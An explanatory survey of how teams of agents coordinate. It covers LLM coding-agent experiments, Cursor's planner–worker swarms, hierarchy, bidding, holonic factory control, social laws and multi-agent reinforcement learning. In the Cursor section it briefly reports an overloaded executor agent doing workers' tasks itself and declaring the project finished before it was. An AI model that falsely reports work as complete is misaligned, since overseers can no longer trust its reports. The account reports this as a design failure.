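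They also cite an experiment in which Ballestero and colleagues paired each of 16 language models with a copy of itself and rewarded the pair for choosing differently. The copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language-model agents sharing a limited resource coordinate no better than people or simple baselines.

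### Measuring noise in a coding team

The most direct measurements of coordination noise come from *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Teams of one to five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, had to write twenty small Python functions, each with its own file, an exact specification and ready-made tests. The three sets of functions made up a mathematics library, a sales data analysis and a program for drawing SVG graphics.

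The researchers also varied how much the functions depended on one another. In the parallel version, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. The mixed version had ten independent functions and a chain of ten, each needing the one before. In the serial version, the chain had 16 functions, which left only four that agents could write at any time.

Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, estimates how much a team can gain from such work. If a share p of a job can be divided among s workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

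S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Mieczkowski and colleagues treated this as an upper bound, with p equal to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. But the formula assumes that only one agent can work during the sequential part. In these jobs, other agents could write the independent functions while one worked through the chain. If every function takes one minute, five agents with a good schedule can therefore finish faster than the formula allows.

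| Version | Amdahl's law, five agents | Best schedule, five agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 3.57 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Serial | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, a program divided up the functions before the agents began, so they did not have to coordinate. Teams gained most on parallel work, less on mixed work and almost nothing on serial work, which is the order Amdahl's law predicts. Even on parallel work, the typical speedup was only 2.19, well below the law's prediction, although Claude's results alone were not significantly below it.

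In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and sent messages to one another. Every round, each agent received a list with the status and owner of all twenty functions. The software prevented agents from claiming a function whose inputs were unfinished, and a lock kept two agents from editing the same file at once.

### Clashes over the work

Agents still clashed in three ways, including editing the same file in the same round, so that one version replaced the other, and rewriting files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round. A lock makes agents take turns, but it doesn't ensure that the later agent reads what the earlier one wrote.

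Agents could duplicate each other's work even in the first round. In one Gemini team, all three agents claimed the same function, which formats numbers for SVG. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three, so their versions were also incompatible. All agents in a round reply at the same time, so the three had seen the same list of unclaimed functions, and none could see what the others were about to claim.

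Choosing at random would not have been enough to prevent such clashes. At the start of the parallel version, agents can claim any of 19 functions. If five agents each pick one at random, there is a 44% chance that at least two pick the same one. In the serial version, only five functions are open at the start, and the chance is 96%. If all five copies of a model take the first function on the list, a clash is certain.

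Agents also began work before its inputs existed. In a team of four Claude agents, one reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked on function 5 and that the code for functions 6 to 16 was already written. Work done this early may turn out fine, but it relies on guesses. In the SVG set, for example, the function that formats coordinates uses the one that formats numbers, so an agent that writes the coordinate function too early has to guess how many decimal places it will receive.

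These clashes showed up as failed tests. The self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests during a run, compared with 4 for the teams with pre-assigned work, and they failed more tests with each of the three models.

### Messages and negotiation

Agents can reduce clashes by telling one another more, but the work of sending and absorbing messages rises quickly with the size of the team. If each of n agents sends every other agent a message, the total is n(n − 1), which is 20 messages for five agents and 9,900 for a hundred. If one agent instead acts as coordinator and exchanges one message each way with each of the others, the totals are 8 and 198.

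Agents can use far more tokens reading messages than writing them, because a language-model agent typically processes its whole conversation again each time it replies. If five agents each send the others one 100-token message per round, they write 10,000 tokens in 20 rounds. But each agent has to reread the others' earlier messages every round, which adds up to 76,000 tokens per agent and 380,000 for the team.

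Mieczkowski and colleagues found that the self-organising teams sent significantly more messages than the pre-assigned ones, and that the number rose with team size. They did not estimate how steeply it rose, so the n(n − 1) growth remains a worst case here. Many messages were useless. In one Gemini run on mixed work, 45% of replies contributed nothing, and in several of these an idle agent congratulated the agent working through the chain.

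Those agents had nothing to do because the work could not be split five ways. Others spent rounds deciding who should do what. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but finished no work. These too were more common in self-organising teams.

Agents can spend more time negotiating over a task than they would waste by duplicating it. Suppose two agents want to write the same function, and in each round each gives way with a probability of one half. Exactly one gives way half the time, so settling who writes it takes two rounds on average, or four rounds of agent time. If writing the function takes one round, letting both agents write it wastes only one round of agent time. If both instead follow a fixed rule of giving way whenever another agent wants the function, they will both give way, see that it is free and both claim it again.

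### Speed, tokens and stragglers

In self-organising teams, coordination noise outweighed the gain from working in parallel. The median speedup was 1.36 for pre-assigned teams and 0.88 for self-organising ones, so a typical self-organising team took longer than one agent working alone. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens but were no faster.

Pre-assigned teams could be wasteful too. On serial work, which cannot be done in parallel however well it is divided, they used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, for a speedup of 1.13.

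Self-organising teams did better on one measure, the delay caused by stragglers, which are slow agents that others must wait for. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent in a round took than the average agent. The median gap was 2.64 seconds in pre-assigned teams and 1.42 seconds in self-organising ones. Free agents can pick up what a slow teammate has not finished, whereas an agent with a fixed share of the work keeps it however slowly it is going. Among pre-assigned teams, the gap was 1.73 seconds on parallel work and 3.91 seconds on mixed work, where a slow agent holds up the later tasks that depend on it. The gain in responsiveness from self-organising, about a second per round, was too small to make up for the clashes.

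### The coordinator that cost nothing

The comparison has a weakness, because no agent acted as coordinator in the pre-assigned teams. A program sorted the functions by their dependencies, gave each chain to a single agent and assigned the rest in turn. It used no tokens, made no mistakes and caused no delays. It also knew every dependency beforehand, so it resembles the fully informed centre of team theory more than a coordinator that has to discover them.

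Other features of the experiment favoured the self-organising teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated any runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that still failed. Only self-organising teams needed repeats: 60 with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and 5 with Gemini. The published figures therefore leave out some of the noisiest runs.

A follow-up from the same group added a working coordinator to the comparison. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests a shared record of tasks, but it also compares a leader and four workers with five agents of equal standing. The teams ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 and had to explore a dataset or debug or extend a code library. Each arrangement had 60 trials.

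| Average per trial | Leader and four workers | Five equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% |
| Time (successful trials) | 5.9 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Tokens (successful trials) | 379,000 | 419,000 |
| Overwrites of a teammate's earlier work | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Simultaneous writes to one function | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Characters written but not used | 45,436 | 78,062 |
| Messages | 31.4 | 34.8 |

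The equal agents still made more noise, overwriting one another 55% more often and discarding 72% more text. But they finished in about two thirds of the time, and the small difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. With a real coordinator, central control reduced noise without making the team faster. Much of the speed advantage in the earlier experiment probably came from task assignments that were perfect and took no time, although the jobs also differed between the two studies.

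The leader's teams also had noise, with nearly 23 overwrites per trial. A language-model leader can assign overlapping work, and its workers can stray from their assignments. The difference in messages was also small, at about 11%. With only five agents, the n(n − 1) problem is still minor.

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues also tested a fixed plan, which a leader drew up at the start and nobody could change. When the team had to extend a library and knew in advance which functions it needed, the fixed plan scored 40%, compared with 23% for the leader who assigned work along the way. In debugging, where agents discover the work as they go, the fixed plan scored 44%, compared with 90% for the leader with workers and 100% for the equal agents. Assigning work beforehand is therefore a good way to avoid noise only when the team already knows what the work is. Fixed plans also led to stragglers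 again. An assigned piece of work took 76 seconds on average, but one in twenty took at least 294 seconds.

### Larger teams

Neither experiment used more than five agents. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran teams of 4 to 256 agents on synthetic business tasks, such as planning a change to a company's security system. A separate language model scored the quality of the results from 0.25 to 1, so the scores may reflect that model's biases, such as favoring long answers.

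In one test, eight agents that chose their roles simultaneously, knowing only who had done what on earlier tasks, scored 0.503. Dochkina blames duplicated roles, since no agent could see what the others were doing. Letting every agent announce its intended role before the final choice doubled the number of model calls but raised the score only to 0.510. Dochkina notes that intentions can change between the announcement and the decision. Agents that all revise their plans in response to the same announcements may duplicate other roles instead, much like the agents that move between two machines.

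A coordinator that assigned the roles raised the score to 0.640. The best result, 0.724, came from agents that worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles after reading everything that earlier agents had finished. This order also beat the coordinator, 0.875 to 0.767, in a test with 16 agents and a stronger model. Taking turns removes the cause of most clashes, because no agent has to act while others are changing the situation. But it is slower than working in parallel. If each turn takes 30 seconds, eight agents need four minutes and 256 agents need more than two hours.

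Dochkina found that on the simplest tasks, a team of 256 agents did no better or worse than a team of 64 but cost 4.6 times as much. About 45% of the agents in the largest team chose not to take part. A team can therefore grow without noise lowering its quality if surplus agents sit out, but those agents then contribute nothing.

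## How do hierarchy, bidding and bounded local autonomy divide authority?

One coordinator can't keep up with a large team, and agents that settle everything among themselves get in each other's way. Hierarchy, bidding and bounded autonomy are ways of sharing decisions that fall between these extremes.

### Hierarchy

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a classic argument for hierarchy. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Walls that insulate well separate its rooms, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building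 is at nearly the same temperature.

Simon concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run the others affect it only through an aggregate, here the average temperature of each room. Once the cubicles in a room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

For the factory, this means putting cells that often pass jobs to each other in the same area. The area agent then sees both cells involved in most problems, and the plant agent can work from a few totals for each area. Those totals are accurate enough only if the areas are nearly independent, and the shared energy budget weakens that independence. Simon found a similar exception in national economies, where consumption has strong links to most industries, and he had to adjust the theory for it.

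Grouping can save a lot of communication. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, from The Decoder, reports that 64 AI instances wrote over a million lines of code in 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. If any agent in a team of 64 may talk to any other, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. If the team instead has a leader for every four workers, a branch leader for every four of those leaders, and one leader at the top, it needs 21 leaders but only 64 + 16 + 4 = 84 links.

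In a hierarchy, a problem between two workers has to go up to a leader above both of them, and the decision has to come back down.

| Where the two workers sit | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Leaders involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group of four | 96 | 5% | 1 |
| Same branch, different groups | 384 | 19% | 3 |
| Different branches | 1,536 | 76% | 5 |

If each leader takes 30 seconds, a problem within a group takes 30 seconds to settle and one between branches takes two and a half minutes, even without queues.

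The load on the top leader depends on how well the groups match the work. Suppose each worker runs into a problem with another once every ten minutes, so the team raises 6.4 problems a minute. If the other worker is equally likely to be anyone, 4.9 of these reach the top leader, who can handle only two a minute. With the same tree, if 90% of problems stay within a group and 2% cross between branches, the top leader gets one about every eight minutes.

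Failures do less damage in a hierarchy than in a team with one coordinator. If a group's leader fails, its four workers lose contact with the rest of the team. If the top leader fails, all 64 workers can keep working, but nobody can settle problems between branches.

Simon's parable of two watchmakers shows another benefit of working in separate pieces. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker's unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies. With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because on average Tempus adds parts 2.3 million times per watch and Hora about 1,170 times.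 Similarly, if an agent crashes during a small, separate task, the team loses only its work on that task.

Different levels of a hierarchy may also have different goals. Suppose the plant agent's goal is to finish every job on time, but it scores each area on the number of jobs completed per hour. One area has a single free machine, ten jobs that take six minutes each, and one job that takes an hour and is due in 90 minutes. If the area does the short jobs first, it finishes ten jobs in the first hour instead of one, but the long job is half an hour late. The area's summary shows a high completion rate, so the plant agent may not detect the problem until the deadline has passed.

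### Bidding

In a hierarchy, a leader has to know which subordinate is best placed to take a job, whereas with bidding the subordinates supply that information. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out rules for bidding and simulates their use in a network of computers that together map vehicle traffic over a wide area. An agent with a task to hand out is the task's manager, and the agent that takes it on is the contractor. These roles apply to one task at a time, so the same agent can manage one task and be a contractor for another.

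A contract goes through four steps:

1. The manager announces the task. It gives a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. In Smith's example, computer 25 needs signal data and invites bids from computers in area A that have a sensor.
2. Idle agents rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one they prefer. The sensor computers prefer the nearest manager, and they wait until just before its deadline in case a closer one makes an announcement. Computer 42 then sends computer 25 its position and a list of its three sensors.
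3. The manager awards the contract. Here it wants bidders that cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and it gives computer 42 a contract for two of its three.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

Each side chooses using what it knows. The manager knows what coverage it needs, and the sensor computer knows which manager is nearest.

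Bidding can take many messages. Suppose one of 64 agents, the manager, has a task and all the others bid. If each message goes to a single recipient, the task takes 63 announcements, 63 bids, an award and a report, or 128 messages. If the bidding conditions rule out all but five agents, the total falls to 70, or to 8 if the manager can broadcast one announcement to everyone. Smith also lets a manager skip the bidding if it has already chosen an agent, which takes three messages: an award, an acceptance and a report. When most agents are busy, announcements would mostly go unanswered, so the protocol lets idle agents announce that they are available instead.

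No single failure can completely block the bidding. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. Contractors also keep the results of recently finished contracts, which makes it easier to recover if a manager fails.

A weakness of bidding is that it can be short-sighted. Suppose there are two machines and two jobs, with these running times in minutes:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
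|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Job 2 | 5 | 20 |

If the manager announces job 1 first, A wins it with the faster bid. When job 2 comes up a moment later, only B is free to bid, and the work takes 20 minutes. If the manager had announced job 2 first, A would have won it, B would have taken job 1, and the work would have taken 6 minutes. The manager could reject B's slow bid and wait for A, but that would still take 10 minutes. Each award goes to the best available bidder, but the manager doesn't consider job 2 when awarding job 1. Collecting bids on both jobs before awarding either would solve this, but one agent would then have to make a small central decision by comparing the combinations.

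Urgent tasks can also be delayed. Bids in Smith's version are binding, and an agent may have several open, so it can win several tasks at once. It does them in the order they arrive, even if the last one is the most urgent. Smith considered letting agents refuse awards, which would add at least one message per task, and limiting each agent to one open bid, which would leave agents idle while they waited for the outcome.

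Smith recommends the contract net protocol for problems that split into relatively independent subtasks. A factory cell can account for its own queue and setup time when it bids for a job, but not for the energy that other cells are about to use.

### Holons and bounded autonomy

*The Evolution of Control Architectures for Automated Manufacturing Systems* (Dilts, Boyd and Whorms, 1991) distinguishes centralised, hierarchical and heterarchical control of factories, plus a looser hierarchy whose lower units have some freedom to deal with one another directly. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* documents how later heterarchical designs brought back some of the advantages of hierarchy.

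Engineers in the 1980s also tried to link automatic workstations into fully automated factories. In *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017) say that the attempt failed because the workstations' designers had not made them easy to fit into a larger system. That failure led Van Brussel and Valckenaers to start a research programme on "design for the unexpected".

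Holonic control grew out of this kind of work. Koestler introduced the word holon in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), combining the Greek *holos*, "whole", with the ending of words like "proton". A holon is a whole with its own parts and is also part of something larger. A factory cell is a holon because it runs its own machines but belongs to an area.

*Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (Van Brussel et al., 1998) describes PROSA, which divides authority by subject. A resource holon represents a machine or other equipment, a product holon holds the knowledge of how to make a product, and an order holon sees one job through to completion. The order holon finds out from the product holon which operations a part needs and arranges them with the resource holons. Staff holons can advise the others.

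*ADACOR* (Leitão and Restivo, 2006) gives supervisors a stronger role, but only while production runs to plan. Each machine's holon has an autonomy factor, normally low, which reflects how far it acts independently of its supervisor. The supervisor proposes an efficient schedule, and the machines usually accept it. They can refuse, and the supervisor then has to find an alternative.

When a machine breaks down, its holon first tries to fix the problem itself. If it can't, it raises its autonomy factor, estimates how long recovery will take and leaves a signal with its supervisor. The longer the estimate, the stronger the signal, which Leitão and Restivo compare to a pheromone. The signal weakens at each level of supervisors, so nearby machines react more than distant ones. They raise their own autonomy factors and will probably reject the supervisor's proposals for the time being. The holons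 responsible for jobs then deal directly with the machines, which bid for the remaining operations.

When the estimated recovery time ends, the holons check whether the signal has faded. If it hasn't, they wait for another period of the same length. Once it has, they lower their autonomy factors, the supervisor adjusts its schedule to fit what the machines arranged in the meantime, and the holons accept its proposals again. A short estimate keeps the system more stable, but the period may end before the machine is working again.

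Leitão and Restivo (2005), in *Implementation and Validation of a Holonic Manufacturing Control System*, ran the same software on a partly simulated plant in Porto with a permanent supervisor, with no supervisor, and with ADACOR's adjustable supervision. One turning machine had a 25% probability of failure, and each failure destroyed the part and stopped the machine for 60 seconds. With 18 orders to complete, failures reduced productivity by 9.5% with a permanent supervisor, 7.0% with none and 5.6% with ADACOR.

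The plant with a permanent supervisor lost the largest share of its output to failures, but Leitão and Restivo's trend lines still put its output about 6% above that of the plant without one at that load. Without failures, ADACOR did exactly as well as the permanent supervisor because it was organised in the same way. Leitão and Restivo call these results preliminary, and every stoppage lasted exactly one minute, which made recovery times unusually easy to predict.

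Looser supervision could also let the team exceed shared limits such as its energy budget. One way to prevent this is to give each cell a fixed share of the energy and let it reroute jobs freely within that share.

### Cursor's coding agents

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried several of these arrangements when it had hundreds of agents work on one program. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described the work in January 2026, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* added detail a month later.

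At first, the agents had equal standing. They shared a file that listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. If an agent needs the lock for a share s of the time a task takes, the team can work no faster than 1/s agents that never wait. By that formula, the speed of two or three agents would mean that each task required the lock for between a third and a half of the time.

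Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it, and the agent had to reread it and retry. Lin found this simpler and more robust. A crashed agent no longer blocks the others, because it isn't holding a lock.

How much work a conflict wastes depends on how the system resolves it. Chroma, which makes software for storing AI agents' knowledge, at first used Git to combine agents' changes. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that Git threw away more finished work than anything else the company tried. Git compares text line by line, which suits code better than notes that agents keep summarising and reorganising.

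Even without locks, none of Cursor's agents took responsibility for the hard problems. They made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. In Smith's protocol, if every agent ranks a task too low to bid for, its manager can announce it again later or do it itself. Cursor's agents were equals and had no manager to do either. In the five-agent experiment by Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, however, equal agents did about as well as a team with a leader, so this problem may depend on the size of the team or the project.

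Next, Cursor gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote out the whole plan, an executor gave tasks to workers and made sure they completed the plan, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had gone in the wrong direction couldn't correct course until the next round.

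Cursor then removed the separate planner and let the executor plan as it worked. This overloaded the executor, which had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, make edits and merge the results. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished before it was.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When a planner's share of the work is too large, it gives full responsibility for parts of it to subplanners, which can create their own subplanners. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code without talking to other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a note on what it did, including any concerns or departures from the instructions. Planners can change their plans in response.

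Authority over the finished code is looser than authority over the tasks. Cursor had added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, but removed it when it became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Accepting a small, steady rate of errors kept the work moving, but the code then needs a clean-up before release.

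Cursor used these agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for about a week, made up to about 1,000 changes an hour and wrote over a million lines of code. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that people were sceptical at first, partly because the project was failing its automatic checks and had no build instructions. Once instructions were available, he compiled the browser and found that it worked, with visible glitches such as a garbled tab name.

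These are Cursor's reports on its own system, and they include no controlled comparison of the designs. The company also changed models and instructions along the way, so the improvement can't be credited to the planner tree alone. Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than either the models or the software that runs the agents.

Cursor came closer to a controlled test in July 2026. In Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an old and a new version of the system each had to reimplement the database program SQLite using only its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old version passed 11% to 77%. But the new version differed in many ways, including its software for tracking changes and its code review methods, so the runs do not show how much each difference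 contributed.

Both versions had planners and workers, so a tree of planners is not enough by itself to keep conflicts low. With Grok 4.5, the old version had more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Cursor paused it, less than two hours into the run. The new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

In the old version, planners on different branches of the tree would unknowingly build the same component in different ways. The Grok run produced three separate SQL packages. Only a planner above both branches could have seen the overlap, and it had left the design decision to the planners below. In the new version, planners must make such decisions themselves and check that no two branches are deciding the same question.

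Cursor also moved the job of merging conflicting changes from workers to a neutral agent, because workers used to overwrite the other change or abandon their own.

Workers have gained some authority too. The models had learned to leave a program's core code alone, even when it needed to change. An agent may now make a small change outside its own area if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to build, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and update their parts.

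## Can rules agreed in advance keep independent agents consistent?

If agents settle beforehand what each will do in the situations that may come up, they can act on what they see without asking anyone. Drivers do this when they all keep to the same side of the road. The pre-assigned coding teams were an extreme case, since a program had assigned every function before they began.

### Social laws

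Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, call a rule agreed in advance a social law. Their example is a building full of mobile robots. One programmer could plan for all the robots, but would have to reprogram them whenever a robot joined or left. Each robot could instead plan for itself and resolve conflicts as they arose, but then a central arbiter might get too many requests to handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without an arbiter or negotiation.

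A law can also be too strict. Shoham and Tennenholtz study robots that move one point at a time on an n × n grid and must never occupy the same point. If the robots cannot sense each other, the law makes them all follow one fixed loop through every point. They never collide, but to reach the point just behind it, a robot must travel almost the whole loop, which takes 999,999 steps on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid.

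Robots that can sense others one point away can follow a looser law. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid. Robots enter each junction in order of arrival and follow a more elaborate routine inside the blocks between the streets. If the grid is large and has no more than about √n robots, a trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n. When n is 1,000, for example, a 1,000-step trip takes about 3,000 steps. Most of the extra time is a fixed wait inside the destination block, which gives other robots time to get clear. A robot can switch off its engine while it waits, so a long trip uses almost no extra energy.

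A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its goals. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore look for the law that restricts agents least while still letting all of them reach their goals. This leaves them the most room to adapt when their abilities or objectives change. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, but a designer has to do it only once, unless the system itself changes.

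In the factory, a social law can keep two broken cells from sending jobs to the last free space in the same neighbouring cell. Suppose the twelve cells are numbered in a ring, and each sends its stranded jobs only to the next cell, which reserves one space for them. Two broken cells then never compete for a space, and they exchange no messages. But if cells 5 and 6 are both down, cell 5 has to send its job to a cell that cannot do it, while other cells' reserved spaces stand empty. When two randomly chosen cells are down, they are neighbours 18% of the time.

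The theory assumes that agents obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for some agents. In the factory, a cell judged on its own backlog has a reason to fill its reserved space with its own jobs.

### Promises, and when to drop them

Social laws cover situations the designer foresaw. Agents can also make agreements as they go, and others then rely on them. Jennings argued in *Commitments and conventions* (1993) that all coordination comes down to commitments, which are pledges to do something, and conventions, which are rules for reviewing those pledges when circumstances change.

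Suppose cell 3 has promised to deliver a part to cell 7 at two o'clock, and cell 7 has set up a machine for it. At one o'clock, cell 3's machine breaks down, and the repair will take until five. If the promise is unconditional, cell 3 keeps the job and cell 7 waits three hours for the part. If cell 3 drops the job without telling cell 7, cell 7 waits for a part that will not arrive. Cell 3 needs to report the breakdown to cell 7 immediately, so that cell 7 has an hour to set up for something else.

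One of the conventions Jennings gives would handle this case. Under it, an agent drops a commitment when it has fulfilled it, can no longer fulfil it, or no longer has a reason for it. If the commitment is unfulfilled, the agent must tell every agent that cannot succeed without it. It tells agents that would merely have benefited only if the communication channels have room. So cell 3 must tell cell 7 if cell 3 is the only source of the part, but if cell 7 can get the part elsewhere, cell 3 may stay silent when the channels are full.

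An agent that constantly reviews its commitments has little time for anything else, but one that never reviews them may continue work that has become pointless. Suppose each review takes one minute, a change makes an agent's current work pointless every 200 minutes on average, and the agent notices only at its next review. If it reviews every T minutes, it loses 1/T of its time to reviews and about T/400 to pointless work. The total is smallest at T = 20, where each takes up 5% of its time. If changes come every 50 minutes, the best interval falls to 10 minutes and the total loss doubles to 20%.

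Jennings reports experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did best, and those that reconsidered most readily did worst. But a more sophisticated convention became much more valuable when the environment changed quickly and unpredictably.

A commitment that several agents share needs a stricter convention. If a team is searching for an object, the other agents will keep looking until the one that finds it tells them. Jennings's minimum convention for teams therefore requires a member to inform all the others if it leaves the team or if the status of the shared goal changes. The agents also need to know which convention the others follow. They can negotiate one for each commitment, but that slows them down, so a designer may fix a single convention for everyone.

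### Learning the rules from experience

A designer may not be able to write good rules by hand, and computing the best set of separate plans is intractable in general. Reinforcement learning is an approximate alternative in which agents try actions and gradually favour those that led to higher rewards. The usual version for teams is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative learning. During training, the learning program may use the whole state of the world and every agent's actions. After training, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations and any messages it is allowed to receive.

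Many of these methods give the global information to a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation or a joint action is. In a simulated factory, the critic could take into account that a cell's rerouting used up the energy budget, and training would make that choice less likely. The real cell would never receive the plant's total energy use, but its learned behavior would reflect it.

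Other methods learn a value for each agent's actions. For these to work, the agents' separate best choices must add up to the best joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, define this condition, which they call Individual-Global-Max. If Q(τ, u) is the value of the joint action u given everyone's histories τ, and Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ) is agent i's own value for its action, the condition is

argmax Q(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Q_N(τ_N, u_N)).

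When it holds, ten agents with five actions each can find the best of 9.8 million joint actions by comparing five numbers each.

Two early methods guarantee the condition by restricting how the joint value depends on the agents' values. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the agents' values, so an agent that raises its own value raises the joint value by the same amount. QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows any combination in which the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises. The combination can also depend on the global state, which is available during training.

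### A game that defeats both methods

These restrictions rule out some simple situations. Son and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice. If both play action 1, the team gains 8. If only one does, the team loses 12. Any other combination scores 0.

Suppose the agents explore by choosing at random, each action being equally likely. An agent that plays action 1 meets a partner who also plays it a third of the time, so its average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33. Either other action averages (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The sum of two separate values that best fits the payoffs is badly wrong:

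| Joint action | Real payoff | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 8 | −6.22 |
| Exactly one plays 1 | −12 | −4.89 |
| Neither plays 1 | 0 | −3.56 |

An additive learner therefore settles on actions 2 or 3, earning 0 and missing the payoff of 8. QMIX also failed in Son and colleagues' test. QMIX requires each agent's ranking of its actions to stay the same whatever the other agent does, but in this game action 1 is the best reply to action 1 and the worst reply to any other action.

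If an agent expects its partner to play action 1 with probability p, its average reward is 20p − 12 for action 1 and −12p for any other action, so action 1 is better once p exceeds 3/8. Random exploration gives p = 1/3, so the agents narrowly miss the right answer. An agreement to play action 1 would solve the game at once.

Separate values can also lead agents to the right choice. If each agent values action 1 at 4 and its other actions at 0, the sums for the three rows of the table are 8, 4 and 0. These sums are exact for the best joint action and never too low for the others, which is all QTRAN requires. QTRAN did find the joint action worth 8.

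Researchers still use QMIX widely, but some newer methods avoid the restrictions that it and VDN impose. QTRAN did better than both on some problems, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that newer methods often outperform it. QPLEX, from 2021, splits each agent's value into the worth of the situation and the advantage of each action, then combines each part across agents separately. MAPPO, from 2022, trains each agent's behaviour directly instead of using separate action values, with a critic that sees the global state. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies value decomposition to teams of language models, in which each agent chooses a communication action and the combined choices determine who talks to whom.

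### Does acting separately give up too much?

Even perfectly trained agents lack information when they act alone. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to know where its teammate is to pick the right shelf.

Xu and colleagues kept the centralised training of existing methods but had one network choose every robot's action from their combined observations. In a small simulated warehouse with four robots, the best QPLEX team earned an average reward of 23.20 when the robots acted separately and 44.57 with the central network.

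Xu and colleagues' central network gives each agent its own observation and an average of everyone's, so it needs few extra parameters for each additional agent. This addresses the usual objection that a central network gets too big as the team grows. When the team doubled from four agents to eight, their network grew from 11,650 parameters to 13,190, while an ordinary central network grew from 10,900 to 23,720. But every agent still has to send its observations to the centre at every step. In the simulation these reports arrive instantly and in full, which favours central control.

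An alternative is to train a central team and have separate agents copy it. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) shows why copying can fail. In its example, three agents must each name a number so that the total is 10. Under central control they speak in turn. The first picks 3 or 4 at random, the second always says 3, and the third hears both and says whatever number completes the sum. Separate copies would learn that the first and third agents each say 3 half the time and 4 the other half. Without hearing each other, they would succeed only 50% of the time.

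Their remedy is to keep the central teacher close to behaviour that separate agents can reproduce. For example, it might always play 4, 3, 3. Li and colleagues tested this on 43 tasks. Their agents, acting separately, beat every other method with separate execution on 32 tasks, and every other method, including two with central execution, on 20. The gap between separate and central execution varied widely, as these average scores show. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

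| Task | MAPPO (separate) | Li and colleagues' method (separate) | Sable (central) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents name numbers that add up to a target | 142.5 | 157.6 | 48.4 |
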